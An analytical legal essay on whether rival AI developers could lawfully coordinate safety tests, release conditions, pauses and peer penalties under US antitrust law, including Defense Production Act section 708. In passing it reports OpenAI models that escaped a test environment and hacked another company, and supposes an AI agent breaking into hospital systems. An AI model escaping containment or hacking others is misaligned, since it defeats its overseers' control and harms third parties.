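Suppose, using invented figures, that a coordinated slowdown deprived 30 million subscribers of improvements worth $1 a month for a year. They would lose $360 million, and a court would triple that to $1.08 billion in damages. Each company that joined the agreement would be liable for the whole sum, including the losses of other companies' customers. If five of the six companies settled for $50 million each, the sixth could owe the remaining $830 million and could not make the others contribute. A cautious lawyer would therefore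 worry about letting a company join, even if its part in the agreement was small.

### Ranking the terms of the deadline order

| Term | Antitrust risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Revealing prices, customers or release dates |
| Common tests | Low | Agreeing on what each company must do with its results |
| A shared auditor | Low to moderate | A duty to stop when a rival's model fails |
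| Conditions for release | Moderate to high | Vague criteria, or rivals who vote on each release |
| Coordinated slowdown | Very high | A fixed delay unrelated to any test result |

#### Information, tests and the auditor

The companies already share information about threats. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three rivals were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. Asked about this in April 2026, the Justice Department's antitrust chief declined to discuss the case but told a reporter that such collaboration was "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

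A company can warn a rival about a new way to get past a model's safeguards without revealing what it will charge. But if the company adds that the problem affects a model due out in three weeks, it reveals a launch date, which the rival could use to time its own release. The company can usually leave out such details without making the warning less useful.

Common tests also carry fairly little antitrust risk as long as each company decides for itself how to respond to the results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on publicly released ones. Felstead suggests in a March article that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators' attention. If so, antitrust law discouraged the more useful tests, because testing before release can still prevent harm.

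The companies could lose much of this legal safety by adding commercial terms. For instance, they might agree not to sell a fully tested model below a certain price, so that no company could save money on testing and undercut the rest. Felstead's paper treats this as price fixing, which would be per se illegal however useful the tests were.

#### Four versions of a pause

Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, in which one developer's failed test stops work on similar models at every company, shows where risk rises sharply. Felstead compares the four versions that they describe:

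- **Voluntary pausing.** Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little risk because the companies have no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** The companies sign a contract to commission tests, notify one another of failures and pause. A court could well treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend, but it may still work as an agreement among the companies.
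- **Pausing required by law.** Companies that obey a statute or a valid regulation do not violate antitrust law.

The mutual auditor does not remove the antitrust problem, because a failure at one company still stops work at another. If Anthropic's model failed a test, Google would have to pause a similar model that had not failed any. Felstead thinks the companies would have a reasonable argument that the rule of reason should apply if the auditor were independent, used objective tests and had no discretion.

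The deadline order's conditions for release avoid that problem, because whether Google may release a model depends only on how Google's model performs. But all six companies would still be promising one another not to sell certain products. A court would apply the rule of reason if it saw the agreement as a product safety standard, but might condemn it outright if it saw rivals limiting supply. The companies would have a decent chance of winning if the tests were objective and quick, and a much worse one if a committee of rivals decided when a model was ready.

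A coordinated slowdown is the hardest term to defend. In the closest American precedent, a 1969 case, the Justice Department accused four carmakers and their trade association of using an agreement on pollution-control patents to delay fitting the equipment to cars. The industry had presented the agreement as cooperation against smog. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the claim, but the case shows that the department may regard an agreement about the pace of innovation as an antitrust violation. The carmakers' agreement allegedly made the public less safe. The AI companies would intend the opposite, but they would still have to persuade a court to consider their intentions.

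### Why a working pause proves its own existence

Felstead identifies an awkward problem for anyone designing a coordinated pause. The features that make it work are also the evidence a plaintiff needs.

| Feature | How it helps the pause hold | What it proves in court |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitment | Each company can expect the rest to stop | An agreement exists, and these are its terms |
| Notice of a failed test | Everyone knows when to stop | The companies coordinated their timing |
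| Verification | No company can secretly carry on | Each knew that the others had complied |
| Penalties | Racing no longer pays | No company was free to decide for itself |

A loose understanding between companies would be harder for an antitrust plaintiff to prove, but a company that is unsure whether its rivals will comply will race them. Better inspection and larger penalties could reduce that doubt, but they also create more documents that the plaintiff can use as evidence.

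Strong enforcement can still be legal. Every research partnership and technical standard involves an easily proven agreement, and most are lawful. The companies lose only the defense that they acted separately, and then have to show that what they agreed on was reasonable. They can do that fairly easily for shared tests. To defend a pause, they would have to rely on a safety argument that the Supreme Court has rejected before.

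### Professional Engineers and safety as a defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that forbade members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and that people would die when structures failed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

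The Court held that the rule of reason considers only effects on competition and cannot support "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so anyone who thinks an industry needs an exception has to ask Congress for it. The Court made no finding that cheap engineering was safe.

An AI company that defends a slowdown by saying the race is too dangerous makes almost the same argument. One antitrust expert polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars courts from counting safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The expert also feared that accepting safety as a justification would allow companies to invoke whatever other social goals were fashionable.

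The Court has since maintained this position. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it unanimously told the college sports association to take its request for special treatment based on noncommercial goals to Congress. Lower courts have occasionally been more receptive to such goals. In 1993 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's argument that an agreement among universities on financial aid had opened them to poorer students. But the appeals court could treat this as a benefit to competition, since those students had more colleges to choose from.

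#### The reply from standard setting

The companies could avoid the problem by arguing that common tests improve competition. The engineers' rule denied buyers the information they needed to compare prices, whereas a published test result gives buyers information they could not easily get themselves. Few hospitals can test whether an AI model leaks patient records. Without a common test, they may choose the cheapest model, and a developer that spent money on security gets no reward.

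Courts have long accepted private technical standards on these grounds, and industries use them for electrical equipment, boilers and building materials. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, cites these standards in reply to critics who think courts and agencies can deal with a dangerous AI product after it causes damage. If that worked, Hovenkamp suggests, it is hard to see why so many professional bodies write safety standards in advance. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, told the antitrust agencies that collaboration in AI can help competition because fixed costs are high and companies hold complementary assets.

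This reply works much better for a test than for a ban. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the American Academy of Ophthalmology, which had called a form of eye surgery experimental. Surgeons could still perform the operation and patients could still choose it, so the academy had not restrained anyone. The six companies could rely on this case if they published every model's results and let each developer decide whether to release its model. But if they promised to withhold any model that failed, customers could not buy it, and the companies would need a further justification.

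#### Harm to people who never bought the product

Someone who buys a cheap, badly guarded model isn't harmed when it helps a criminal launch a cyberattack against somebody else. Even well-informed buyers therefore won't demand enough safety, and sellers competing for them won't provide it. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. A court might therefore treat a monitored pause, triggered by a failed test, more leniently.

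The weakness of this reply is that the Court rejected a similar argument in *Professional Engineers*, where the engineers said their rule protected the public, including people who would never hire an engineer. The AI companies could say that an engineered virus could kill far more people than a bridge collapse, but a court that followed the case closely would answer that Congress should consider the size of the danger. The risk to outsiders is therefore a strong reason to pass a statute, but a much weaker defense for companies that act without one.

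#### The reply from narrow tailoring

As a third reply, the companies could concede that they limited competition but argue that they limited it no more than necessary. This argument is strongest at the last step of the rule of reason. An agreement not to release a model that fails the biological weapons test until an auditor confirms the repair affects only that model, and only while the danger lasts. A six-month ban on all new releases would also stop safe models.

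Narrow tailoring is not enough to defend the agreement, however. A plaintiff could propose the still narrower rule that developers publish failed tests and release whatever they like. The companies would reply that publication does not protect the public from an attack, but that is again a safety argument. They could instead argue that withholding dangerous models preserves the market, because one developer's disaster would destroy customers' trust in all AI. The chemical industry's experience after Bhopal suggests that this fear is realistic, but a judge may find it too speculative to justify a ban.

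### When rivals punish a rival

Penalties create a separate legal risk even if the underlying safety rule is reasonable. Courts sometimes treat a group boycott, which is a joint refusal to deal with a company, as illegal per se. Under the deadline order, competitors would judge and punish each other, so the enforcement terms would need their own legal justification.

*Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) is the most uncomfortable precedent for peer enforcement, because the Guild had a very similar system. Its 176 dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and about 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild inspected shops, ran tribunals that decided whether a dress was a copy, circulated the names of offending shops and fined members that kept supplying them. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild and described it as an "extra-governmental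 agency" with its own courts. The Guild's argument that copying was wrong failed because private companies may not jointly punish even unlawful conduct in this way.

The Court left more room for self-regulation in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to cut the private telephone wires connecting them to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, and would not tell him why. The Court said this would normally be an illegal boycott. A federal statute gave the exchange a duty to police its members' dealings, which might have justified the order if Silver had received notice and a hearing. AI companies have no such statute, so they could not count on a hearing to excuse a boycott.

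*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is more helpful to them. A buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se. It held that a plaintiff who wants the per se rule must show that the group has market power or exclusive access to something companies need to compete. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative and lost mainly its share of the profits. The Court also held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

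These cases suggest that the legal risk of a penalty depends on how badly the punished company needs what it loses. Suspending a developer from joint research resembles the expulsion of the stationer, because the developer can carry on with its own research. Withholding urgent security warnings is riskier if the developer cannot get them elsewhere. Cutting off its computing capacity is the riskiest, because it cannot train a frontier model without chips. Google and Nvidia, both of which would have signed the framework, supply much of the world's AI hardware.

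In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), gas companies refused to supply gas for a burner that their association had not approved. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that some of its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead under the per se rule. If cloud companies agreed to refuse computing capacity to any developer that its rivals had not certified, that developer would have a similar complaint.

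A company that signed the framework and then broke it could probably still sue the other signatories. The Supreme Court held in 1968 that taking part in an unlawful arrangement does not automatically prevent a company from suing the others over it. The first company the group punished might therefore sue for triple damages, and that threat would make the others slower to punish it.

The organization that runs the tests could be liable too. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a company that made boiler safety devices was also vice chairman of the society committee that interpreted its boiler code. He helped arrange an official-looking letter suggesting that a new competitor's device did not meet the code, and his company's sales staff showed it to customers. The society had not approved the scheme or profited from it, but the Supreme Court held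 it liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. A standards body staffed by people on loan from OpenAI and Google would face the same risk whenever it ruled on a competitor's model.

### Safeguards that would lower the risk

The companies can derive most of the necessary precautions from these cases:

1. **Write objective criteria before any dispute arises.** A fixed pass mark makes it harder to claim, as the burner manufacturer did, that the tests were arbitrary.
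2. **Keep competitors out of individual decisions.** An auditor or arbitrator with no stake in the result should decide, and anyone with a conflict should withdraw. The mechanical engineers' society let an interested person help to interpret its code.
3. **Give notice, evidence, a hearing and an appeal.** *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* means that a hearing is neither required nor enough. It still produces a record showing that the group punished a broken rule and not a successful rival.
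4. **Avoid penalties that cut off anything essential.** The group can withhold membership benefits more safely than chips, cloud capacity or urgent security warnings.
5. **Let each supplier decide alone.** A cloud company may choose its customers by its own policy. An agreement with other cloud companies to refuse the same customer is much more dangerous.
6. **Limit what the auditor passes on.** The other companies need to know whether a model passed, but not its price, its launch date or how the developer trained it.
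7. **Leave everything else to competition.** The framework should cover named dangers, expire unless the companies renew it, and let any developer exceed its requirements.

A lawyer should also attend the meetings and keep records, as the Justice Department required of the clothing companies in 1996.

Most of these precautions would also improve enforcement, since a neutral judge and clear rules make a penalty more credible, but the fourth conflicts with enforcement. In the earlier example, a penalty had to reach $8 billion to deter a company that stood to gain $2 billion from cheating. The companies could most easily impose losses that large by cutting off the offender's chips or computing capacity, but a court would be most likely to condemn that kind of penalty. If they choose milder penalties to stay within the law, they have to catch cheating far more often to deter it.

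### Could safety rules shut out smaller developers?

A company can exclude rivals without boycotting them by supporting a costly rule that it can afford more easily than they can. Suppose a set of tests costs $20 million per model. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, and 40 percent for one with revenue of $50 million. If the tests keep the smaller company out of the market, the larger one might recover its $20 million by charging higher prices.

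Companies have used safety standards to exclude competitors before. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep a cheaper plastic version out of the National Electrical Code. They claimed that plastic conduit might give off poisonous fumes in a fire, and they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. They won the vote, but a plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and a jury found that the exclusion had cost it $3.8 million, an amount that antitrust law triples. The Supreme Court upheld the manufacturer's victory, ruling that packing the vote was not shielded from antitrust liability in the way that ordinary lobbying of a legislature is.

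One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Officials in Washington made similar accusations against the AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had proposed both three days earlier. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a blunter accusation.

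The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that a particular rule is a sham. A small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, and a test for biological weapons knowledge is not anticompetitive merely because it costs money. If the tests apply only to models above a high capability threshold, most small developers will never have to take them, but those closest to the frontier will, and they are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

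The design of the test is better evidence of its purpose than what the founders say about it. Requiring every developer to employ 200 safety researchers would favor large companies without showing that any model was safe, while requiring models to refuse a set of dangerous requests would apply equally to a company with 20 employees. The six companies would also have a stronger defense if smaller developers helped write the tests and could take them on the same terms.

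### How far the companies disagree about the danger

Huamani reports that in September Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and that Altman replied that OpenAI could start without a waiver or a new law. Anthropic had taken a similar view to Amodei's in 2024, when its submission to a federal agency, quoted in Felstead's paper, asked regulators to explain what safety coordination existing law allows.

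The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Altman was talking about starting work, and each company can admit outside evaluators, as both had promised, without an agreement between them. Amodei thought limits on the rate of progress, a term near the bottom of the risk table, needed government support. OpenAI's statement does not show that its lawyers would approve a signed agreement on release dates.

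Specialists disagree about how much antitrust risk the companies face. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Most of the experts the Chamber polled opposed an exemption. One of them thought a standards organization could deal with safety under existing law, but admitted that legal uncertainty might discourage useful cooperation.

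Felstead gives more weight to that uncertainty. A company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages and follow-on suits even if the company would probably win. A developer unenthusiastic about the framework could also use antitrust law as a respectable excuse to reject inspection or penalties, and the other five would struggle to tell whether the legal concern was sincere.

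Amodei's request also has a gap, since it covers conversations but not agreements. If the companies used a waiver to discuss a slowdown and then agreed on one, a plaintiff would sue over the agreement.

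## Can a president protect the companies from antitrust claims?

A president cannot suspend antitrust law by approving what the companies do. He can tell the Justice Department not to sue them, and officials can explain in advance how they would judge an agreement, but customers, excluded rivals and states could still go to court. The main exception is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies that cooperate at the president's request a defense against all of these plaintiffs but requires close government supervision.

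### The oil companies that officials encouraged

In 1935 the large oil companies that sold gasoline in the Midwest began buying surplus gasoline from small refiners, whose cheap sales were lowering the market price. Each large company took responsibility for buying from particular refiners, known as its "dancing partners". The industry was then operating under one of Roosevelt's codes, and the companies later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. The companies kept buying after the Supreme Court struck down the codes that May. The Justice Department charged them with price fixing and won jury convictions.

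The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Justice William Douglas wrote that officials may have known of the buying programs and "winked at them or tacitly approved them", but that this gave the companies no immunity. Congress had specified how an industry could get immunity under the codes, and the companies had not followed that procedure. In 1973 the Court applied the same rule to an electric utility that relied on its contracts with a federal agency, holding that contracting officers cannot grant immunity from the Sherman Act.

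A president's signature on a safety framework is much more formal than tacit approval, but a president has no more power than a cabinet secretary to change a statute. Congress has again specified a procedure, in section 708. If the six companies in the deadline order cited the president's request as a defense, a judge would probably ask why the government had not used that procedure.

The request would help the companies more in a criminal case. In another 1973 decision, the Supreme Court let a company accused of polluting a river argue that federal regulations had misled it about what the law prohibited. An executive who had relied on the president's public request could make a similar argument. The president can also pardon federal crimes already committed. Neither protection applies to a civil suit for damages.

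### Why a promise not to prosecute is not enough

The Justice Department can decide not to bring a case itself, but it cannot stop customers, rivals or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead points out that federal enforcement decisions do not bind the states. If California's attorney general thinks a safety framework is a cartel, he can go to court without federal approval. He can also use California's own antitrust law, which no federal official can waive.

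The promise may also expire while the companies can still be sued. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue after an injury. If the companies signed the framework on March 7, 2027, a customer harmed that day could wait until March 2031 to sue, more than two years after Trump's term ends. The next administration could also bring a case, especially if the agreement was still operating.

The department could help more by filing a brief in a private case. For example, it could tell the court hearing the ChatGPT subscribers' lawsuit that it considers joint safety tests lawful. Judges take the department's views on antitrust seriously, but they are free to disagree.

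### Guidance, letters and registration

The executive branch and the companies have several more formal tools, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest protection. FTC stands for Federal Trade Commission.

| Tool | Who acts | How long it takes | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration guidelines | The Justice Department and the FTC | Nearly three years for the 2000 version | Joint projects in general | No court, state or private plaintiff |
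| Business review letter | The Justice Department, on request | Usually three to six months | One proposed arrangement | No court, state or private plaintiff |
| Advisory opinion | The FTC, on request | Often months | One proposed arrangement | The FTC until it withdraws the opinion, if the commissioners issued it |
| Joint research registration | The companies notify both agencies | About a month | Joint research and testing, without limits on output | All American courts |
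| Standards registration | The standards body notifies both agencies | About a month | Writing standards and checking compliance | All American courts, but only the body gets lower damages |
| Section 708 agreement | The president or a delegate, and the attorney general | Almost five months in 2020 | Whatever the approved text specifies | All American courts |

#### Collaboration guidelines

The agencies held hearings on joint ventures in June 1997 and issued guidelines for collaborations among competitors in April 2000. They withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, saying among other things that they did not address rapidly changing technologies such as AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, recounts this history in a submission to the agencies and notes that they offered no replacement.

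Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. He later said the "11th hour" decision had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Berger's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* presented the inquiry as a way to build on the 2000 guidelines.

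They were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). As of August 4, they had issued no guidance on cooperation over AI security risks (Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026), and antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in November.

Restoring the old text would not help the six companies much. It contained a "safety zone" for groups with no more than 20 percent of a market, and another for joint research if at least three comparable efforts existed outside the group. The six companies make nearly all frontier models, so they would exceed the 20 percent limit and would have trouble pointing to three comparable outside efforts. To help them, the agencies would have to write guidance specific to AI safety. For instance, they could say that they would judge a release rule under the rule of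 reason if an independent auditor applied it.

The withdrawal left in place a 2014 statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cybersecurity threats. The Competitive Enterprise Institute considers it inadequate for AI because it concentrates on technical data such as the internet addresses that attackers use. A trick that gets a model to explain how to build a weapon is a different kind of information. The 2014 statement is also the best evidence of the limits of guidance, because companies remained uncertain enough, as Just Security recounts, that Congress passed a law protecting the same kind of sharing 20 months later, in December 2015.

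#### Business review letters

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about its own plans. It must describe the plan and hand over all relevant data, and the department then states whether it currently intends to sue. The clothing companies in the 1990s got their answers this way.

The department issued more than 150 of these letters between 1991 and 2021 and then stopped. It reopened the program on July 8, 2026, with what a senior official called an "open invitation" to companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). The law firm warns that a reply may take longer than the usual three to six months because the antitrust division is short-staffed. The department may also refuse to answer, or change its position if the facts change.

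The department's regulations leave it free to sue later, but they also state that it has never brought a criminal case after a company disclosed everything and was told that the department had no present intention to act. A letter would therefore reassure executives worried about prison, but less so about a future civil case, because it records the views of officials who may soon leave. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the division, without a formal announcement, only weeks before the program reopened (Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*).

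A president could get quick answers. In March 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health during the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. The department issued nine letters that year, after years in which companies had made fewer than five requests. But the pandemic requests were mostly about getting more medical supplies to hospitals. A plan to hold back products would take longer to assess, and the companies would have to finish writing it first. If they had a draft on day 60 and the department took even three months, the answer would arrive two months after the deadline.

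#### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC has a similar procedure. The commissioners can issue an opinion themselves if a question is new or of significant public interest, and a question about an AI safety framework would be both. Otherwise the staff may answer, but their advice does not bind the commissioners.

An opinion from the FTC's commissioners offers slightly more protection than the Justice Department's letter. The commission can withdraw its opinion, but under its rules it will not pursue a company that relied on the opinion in good faith, disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. The Justice Department, the states and private plaintiffs can still sue. The companies would also be asking an agency whose chairman has expressed deep suspicion of their motives.

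#### Laws for joint research and standards

Congress has itself reduced the legal risk of some collaborations. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on joint research, requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, even in cases under state antitrust law. Companies that also notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement owe only actual damages, not triple damages, if they lose. The agencies publish a notice but do not approve the venture.

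Joint tests for dangerous capabilities could qualify, because the act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects would fit. Just Security is more pessimistic, because researchers who discover an urgent flaw need to call their counterparts at other companies before anyone has time to write a contract. That is a good objection for emergencies, but the deadline order would produce a written agreement anyway.

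The act's larger gap is that it excludes agreements that restrict output. A coordinated slowdown would not qualify, so registration would not cut the damages in the earlier example from $1.08 billion to $360 million. A release rule might not qualify either, because it limits when each company may sell its own models. The act therefore reduces damages for shared tests, which were already unlikely to lead to large damages.

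In 2004 Congress extended similar treatment to organizations that write technical standards. To qualify, an organization must be open, balance the interests of different groups and allow appeals. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could register if it met these conditions, but it would have difficulty claiming balance if its three founders controlled the votes. Registration would protect only the organization from triple damages, so competitors that helped it write an unlawful standard would still owe the full amount.

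### Section 708 agreements

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the only existing federal procedure on the list that could protect the whole framework, including release conditions and penalties. Congress wrote it so that competitors could work together in a national emergency without fear of antitrust suits. No other part of the Act grants antitrust immunity, so the government could not get the same result by sending the companies priority orders.

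#### How the government makes one

Under the U.S. Code, the president must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or to preparedness programs. He can then consult industry about a voluntary agreement, or delegate the job to a Senate-confirmed official. A delegate must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before talking to the companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to begin.

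A government official chairs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement, and the attorney general and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates. The government must announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Outsiders can attend and submit their views, although the chair may close a meeting to protect information such as trade secrets or classified material. A full transcript must be made. The companies have to keep their records for five years and let the government inspect them.

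Two officials must then approve the text in writing. The official in charge must certify that the agreement is necessary for the national defense. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive agreement or no agreement. The attorney general can veto an agreement, though the FTC's chairman cannot, and can also change or end one later.

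An approved agreement lasts five years unless the officials renew their findings. It usually sets out general principles, and a separate plan of action contains the details. The plan needs the same approval.

#### What the defense covers

A company that follows an approved agreement can use it as a defense in civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under state law. This defense offers far more protection than a letter from the Justice Department, but it has several limits.

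The president must have initiated the agreement, and the government must have actively supervised it. The private talks on a standards authority would therefore not qualify, and neither would a framework that the six companies wrote alone and presented on day 90. A company must also prove that the approved text covered what it did. If the text allowed the companies to delay models that failed a biological weapons test, and executives used a meeting about those delays to agree on subscription prices, the agreement would not protect the price deal. The defense also fails if the plaintiff shows that a company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

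Subscribers could sue even if the companies had a defense, and the companies would then have to produce evidence that they had followed the rules. American law would not protect them in Europe, where all six do business. Europe's top antitrust official argued in September that competition among AI companies reduces risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

The defense in section 708 covers actions that companies take to develop an agreement, as well as actions to carry one out, so properly supervised talks are protected before there is an approved text. That would be especially useful to a president with a deadline. Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for "safety conversations", and section 708 already offers something close to one, except that a federal official would chair the conversations and keep a transcript.

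#### Oil, ships, masks and nuclear fuel

Presidents have mostly used section 708 to get supplies where they were needed. After Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, American oil companies shared information and redirected supplies under an agreement to help countries that had depended on Iranian oil. In August 1956, after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, the government approved a plan for companies to jointly reroute oil to Europe. President Eisenhower, who was pressing Britain and France to withdraw their troops from Egypt, did not let the companies start until November 30.

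Cooperating with the government on shipments during the Suez crisis did not protect oil companies from being prosecuted over prices. In 1958 the Justice Department charged 29 of them with conspiring to raise prices during the crisis. A judge acquitted them in 1960.

The FTC's summary of section 708 gives another example, an agreement by shipping companies to make vessels available to the Defense Department in a military emergency. Such an agreement can exist for years before anybody needs it. AI companies could similarly agree in advance on what they would do if a model escaped.

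The pandemic is the best modern guide to how long the process takes. Trump delegated his section 708 powers to health and homeland security officials on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held its first public meeting on May 21, and the agreement took effect on August 17. It let companies that made and distributed medical supplies coordinate under FEMA's supervision. The first plan of action, for protective equipment such as masks and gloves, followed on December 7.

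Trump has also used section 708 when there was no sudden emergency. In May 2025 he ordered the energy secretary to seek agreements under it with nuclear companies on fuel supply, and the Energy Department announced a consortium in August.

#### Could AI safety qualify?

The Defense Production Act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The president could cite the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The threshold is low because he would only need to find that conditions "may" pose a direct threat, and judges are generally reluctant to second-guess such findings.

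A plaintiff would have a better argument based on the law's purpose. The FTC describes the agreements as solving "production and distribution problems" that impair defense preparedness. The agreements on oil, ships and masks all fit that description, since companies cooperated to supply more of something the country lacked. A safety framework might require them to supply less. The government could answer that the statute itself is broader and allows agreements "to help provide for the national defense". No court has decided whether that phrase covers keeping a dangerous product off the market.

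The answer would probably depend on which term of the agreement was challenged. Shared warnings about attacks and common tests for hacking ability are closely connected to infrastructure protection. A rule against releasing a model that fails those tests is only slightly less connected. Penalties could also qualify for protection if the approved plan specified them, although the attorney general would have to find that milder ones would not work.

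A coordinated slowdown would be the hardest agreement to protect. The attorney general would have to explain why the country needed to delay every new model and not just the ones that failed a test. A developer outside the agreement could challenge that finding in court if the agreement harmed its business. Its lawyers would probably invoke the major questions doctrine, arguing that Congress would have to say clearly that a law for mobilizing supplies includes the power to pause a whole industry.

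#### Is the section in force?

Section 708 was in force on December 6, 2026. It has no expiration date, so it will remain in force even if Congress lets most of the Act lapse on December 11.

The Congressional Research Service does not include the definitions in its list of the Act's permanent provisions. If the Act lapses, the president could still make a voluntary agreement for the "national defense", but the statute would no longer define the term. The government would argue that Congress wanted the permanent sections to keep their old meaning, since they would make little sense otherwise. A plaintiff would argue for the ordinary meaning of the words, which might not cover stopping an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers. The government's argument is stronger, but the companies would be relying on it to protect them from triple damages. A careful president would either emphasize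 military threats in the finding or wait for Congress to renew the Act.

#### Would it fit into 90 days?

The legal waiting periods alone would not prevent this. An official could consult the attorney general, publish the notice during the ten-day waiting period, and hold a first meeting about two weeks after the president's order. FEMA already has general rules for these agreements, so the government would not have to write new ones.

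Drafting and approval would take most of the time. In 2020, FEMA took 88 days to get from its first public meeting to an agreement in force. At that pace, an AI agreement would take effect around day 102, almost two weeks late. FEMA's plan of action came another 112 days later, so an AI plan would come around day 214. The AI plan would most likely contain the tests, release conditions and penalties, because the agreement itself would contain only general terms.

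Six companies might move faster than an agency managing a pandemic, but they would have to agree on harder matters, including how to punish one another, which mask manufacturers did not have to decide. The deadline order could probably produce a general agreement in 90 days if the attorney general made it a priority, and detailed peer enforcement in six months to a year.

The president could change the order to make day 90 the deadline for a complete draft negotiated under section 708, and let the companies begin enforcing it after approval. The companies would have antitrust protection during the talks, and the attorney general would have time to examine the penalties. But rivals often settle the hardest points in private, and any bargaining outside the supervised meetings would lack that protection.

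Supervision would also make the arrangement very different from the companies "policing each other", as Trump described it. A federal official would chair the talks, the attorney general could reject the result, and the government would oversee enforcement. The companies could still write the tests and judge breaches, but as part of a government program. That may be an improvement, since the chemical industry performed poorly when nobody outside it checked.

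### The dispute over a waiver in 2026

None of the companies' public requests centered on section 708. After the September calls for a slower pace, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360. Amodei had publicly asked only for the narrow waiver for conversations. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to put an exemption into the annual defense bill.

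The combination of requests made Ferguson suspicious. In remarks that Godoy called the first public sign of the administration's view, Ferguson said the companies were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". An exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other. In October, Law360 reported that the administration had called the exemption bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect the companies' market from rivals.

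That argument is strongest against an unconditional exemption and weaker against section 708, which requires the attorney general to look for a less anticompetitive alternative and normally lets outsiders attend the meetings. Still, an administration that had dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors would find it awkward to certify a few months later that the national defense depended on granting it.

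Officials were friendlier to cooperation against Chinese developers. In April the White House had promised to help American companies coordinate against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem. The administration therefore seems to object mainly to slowing down.

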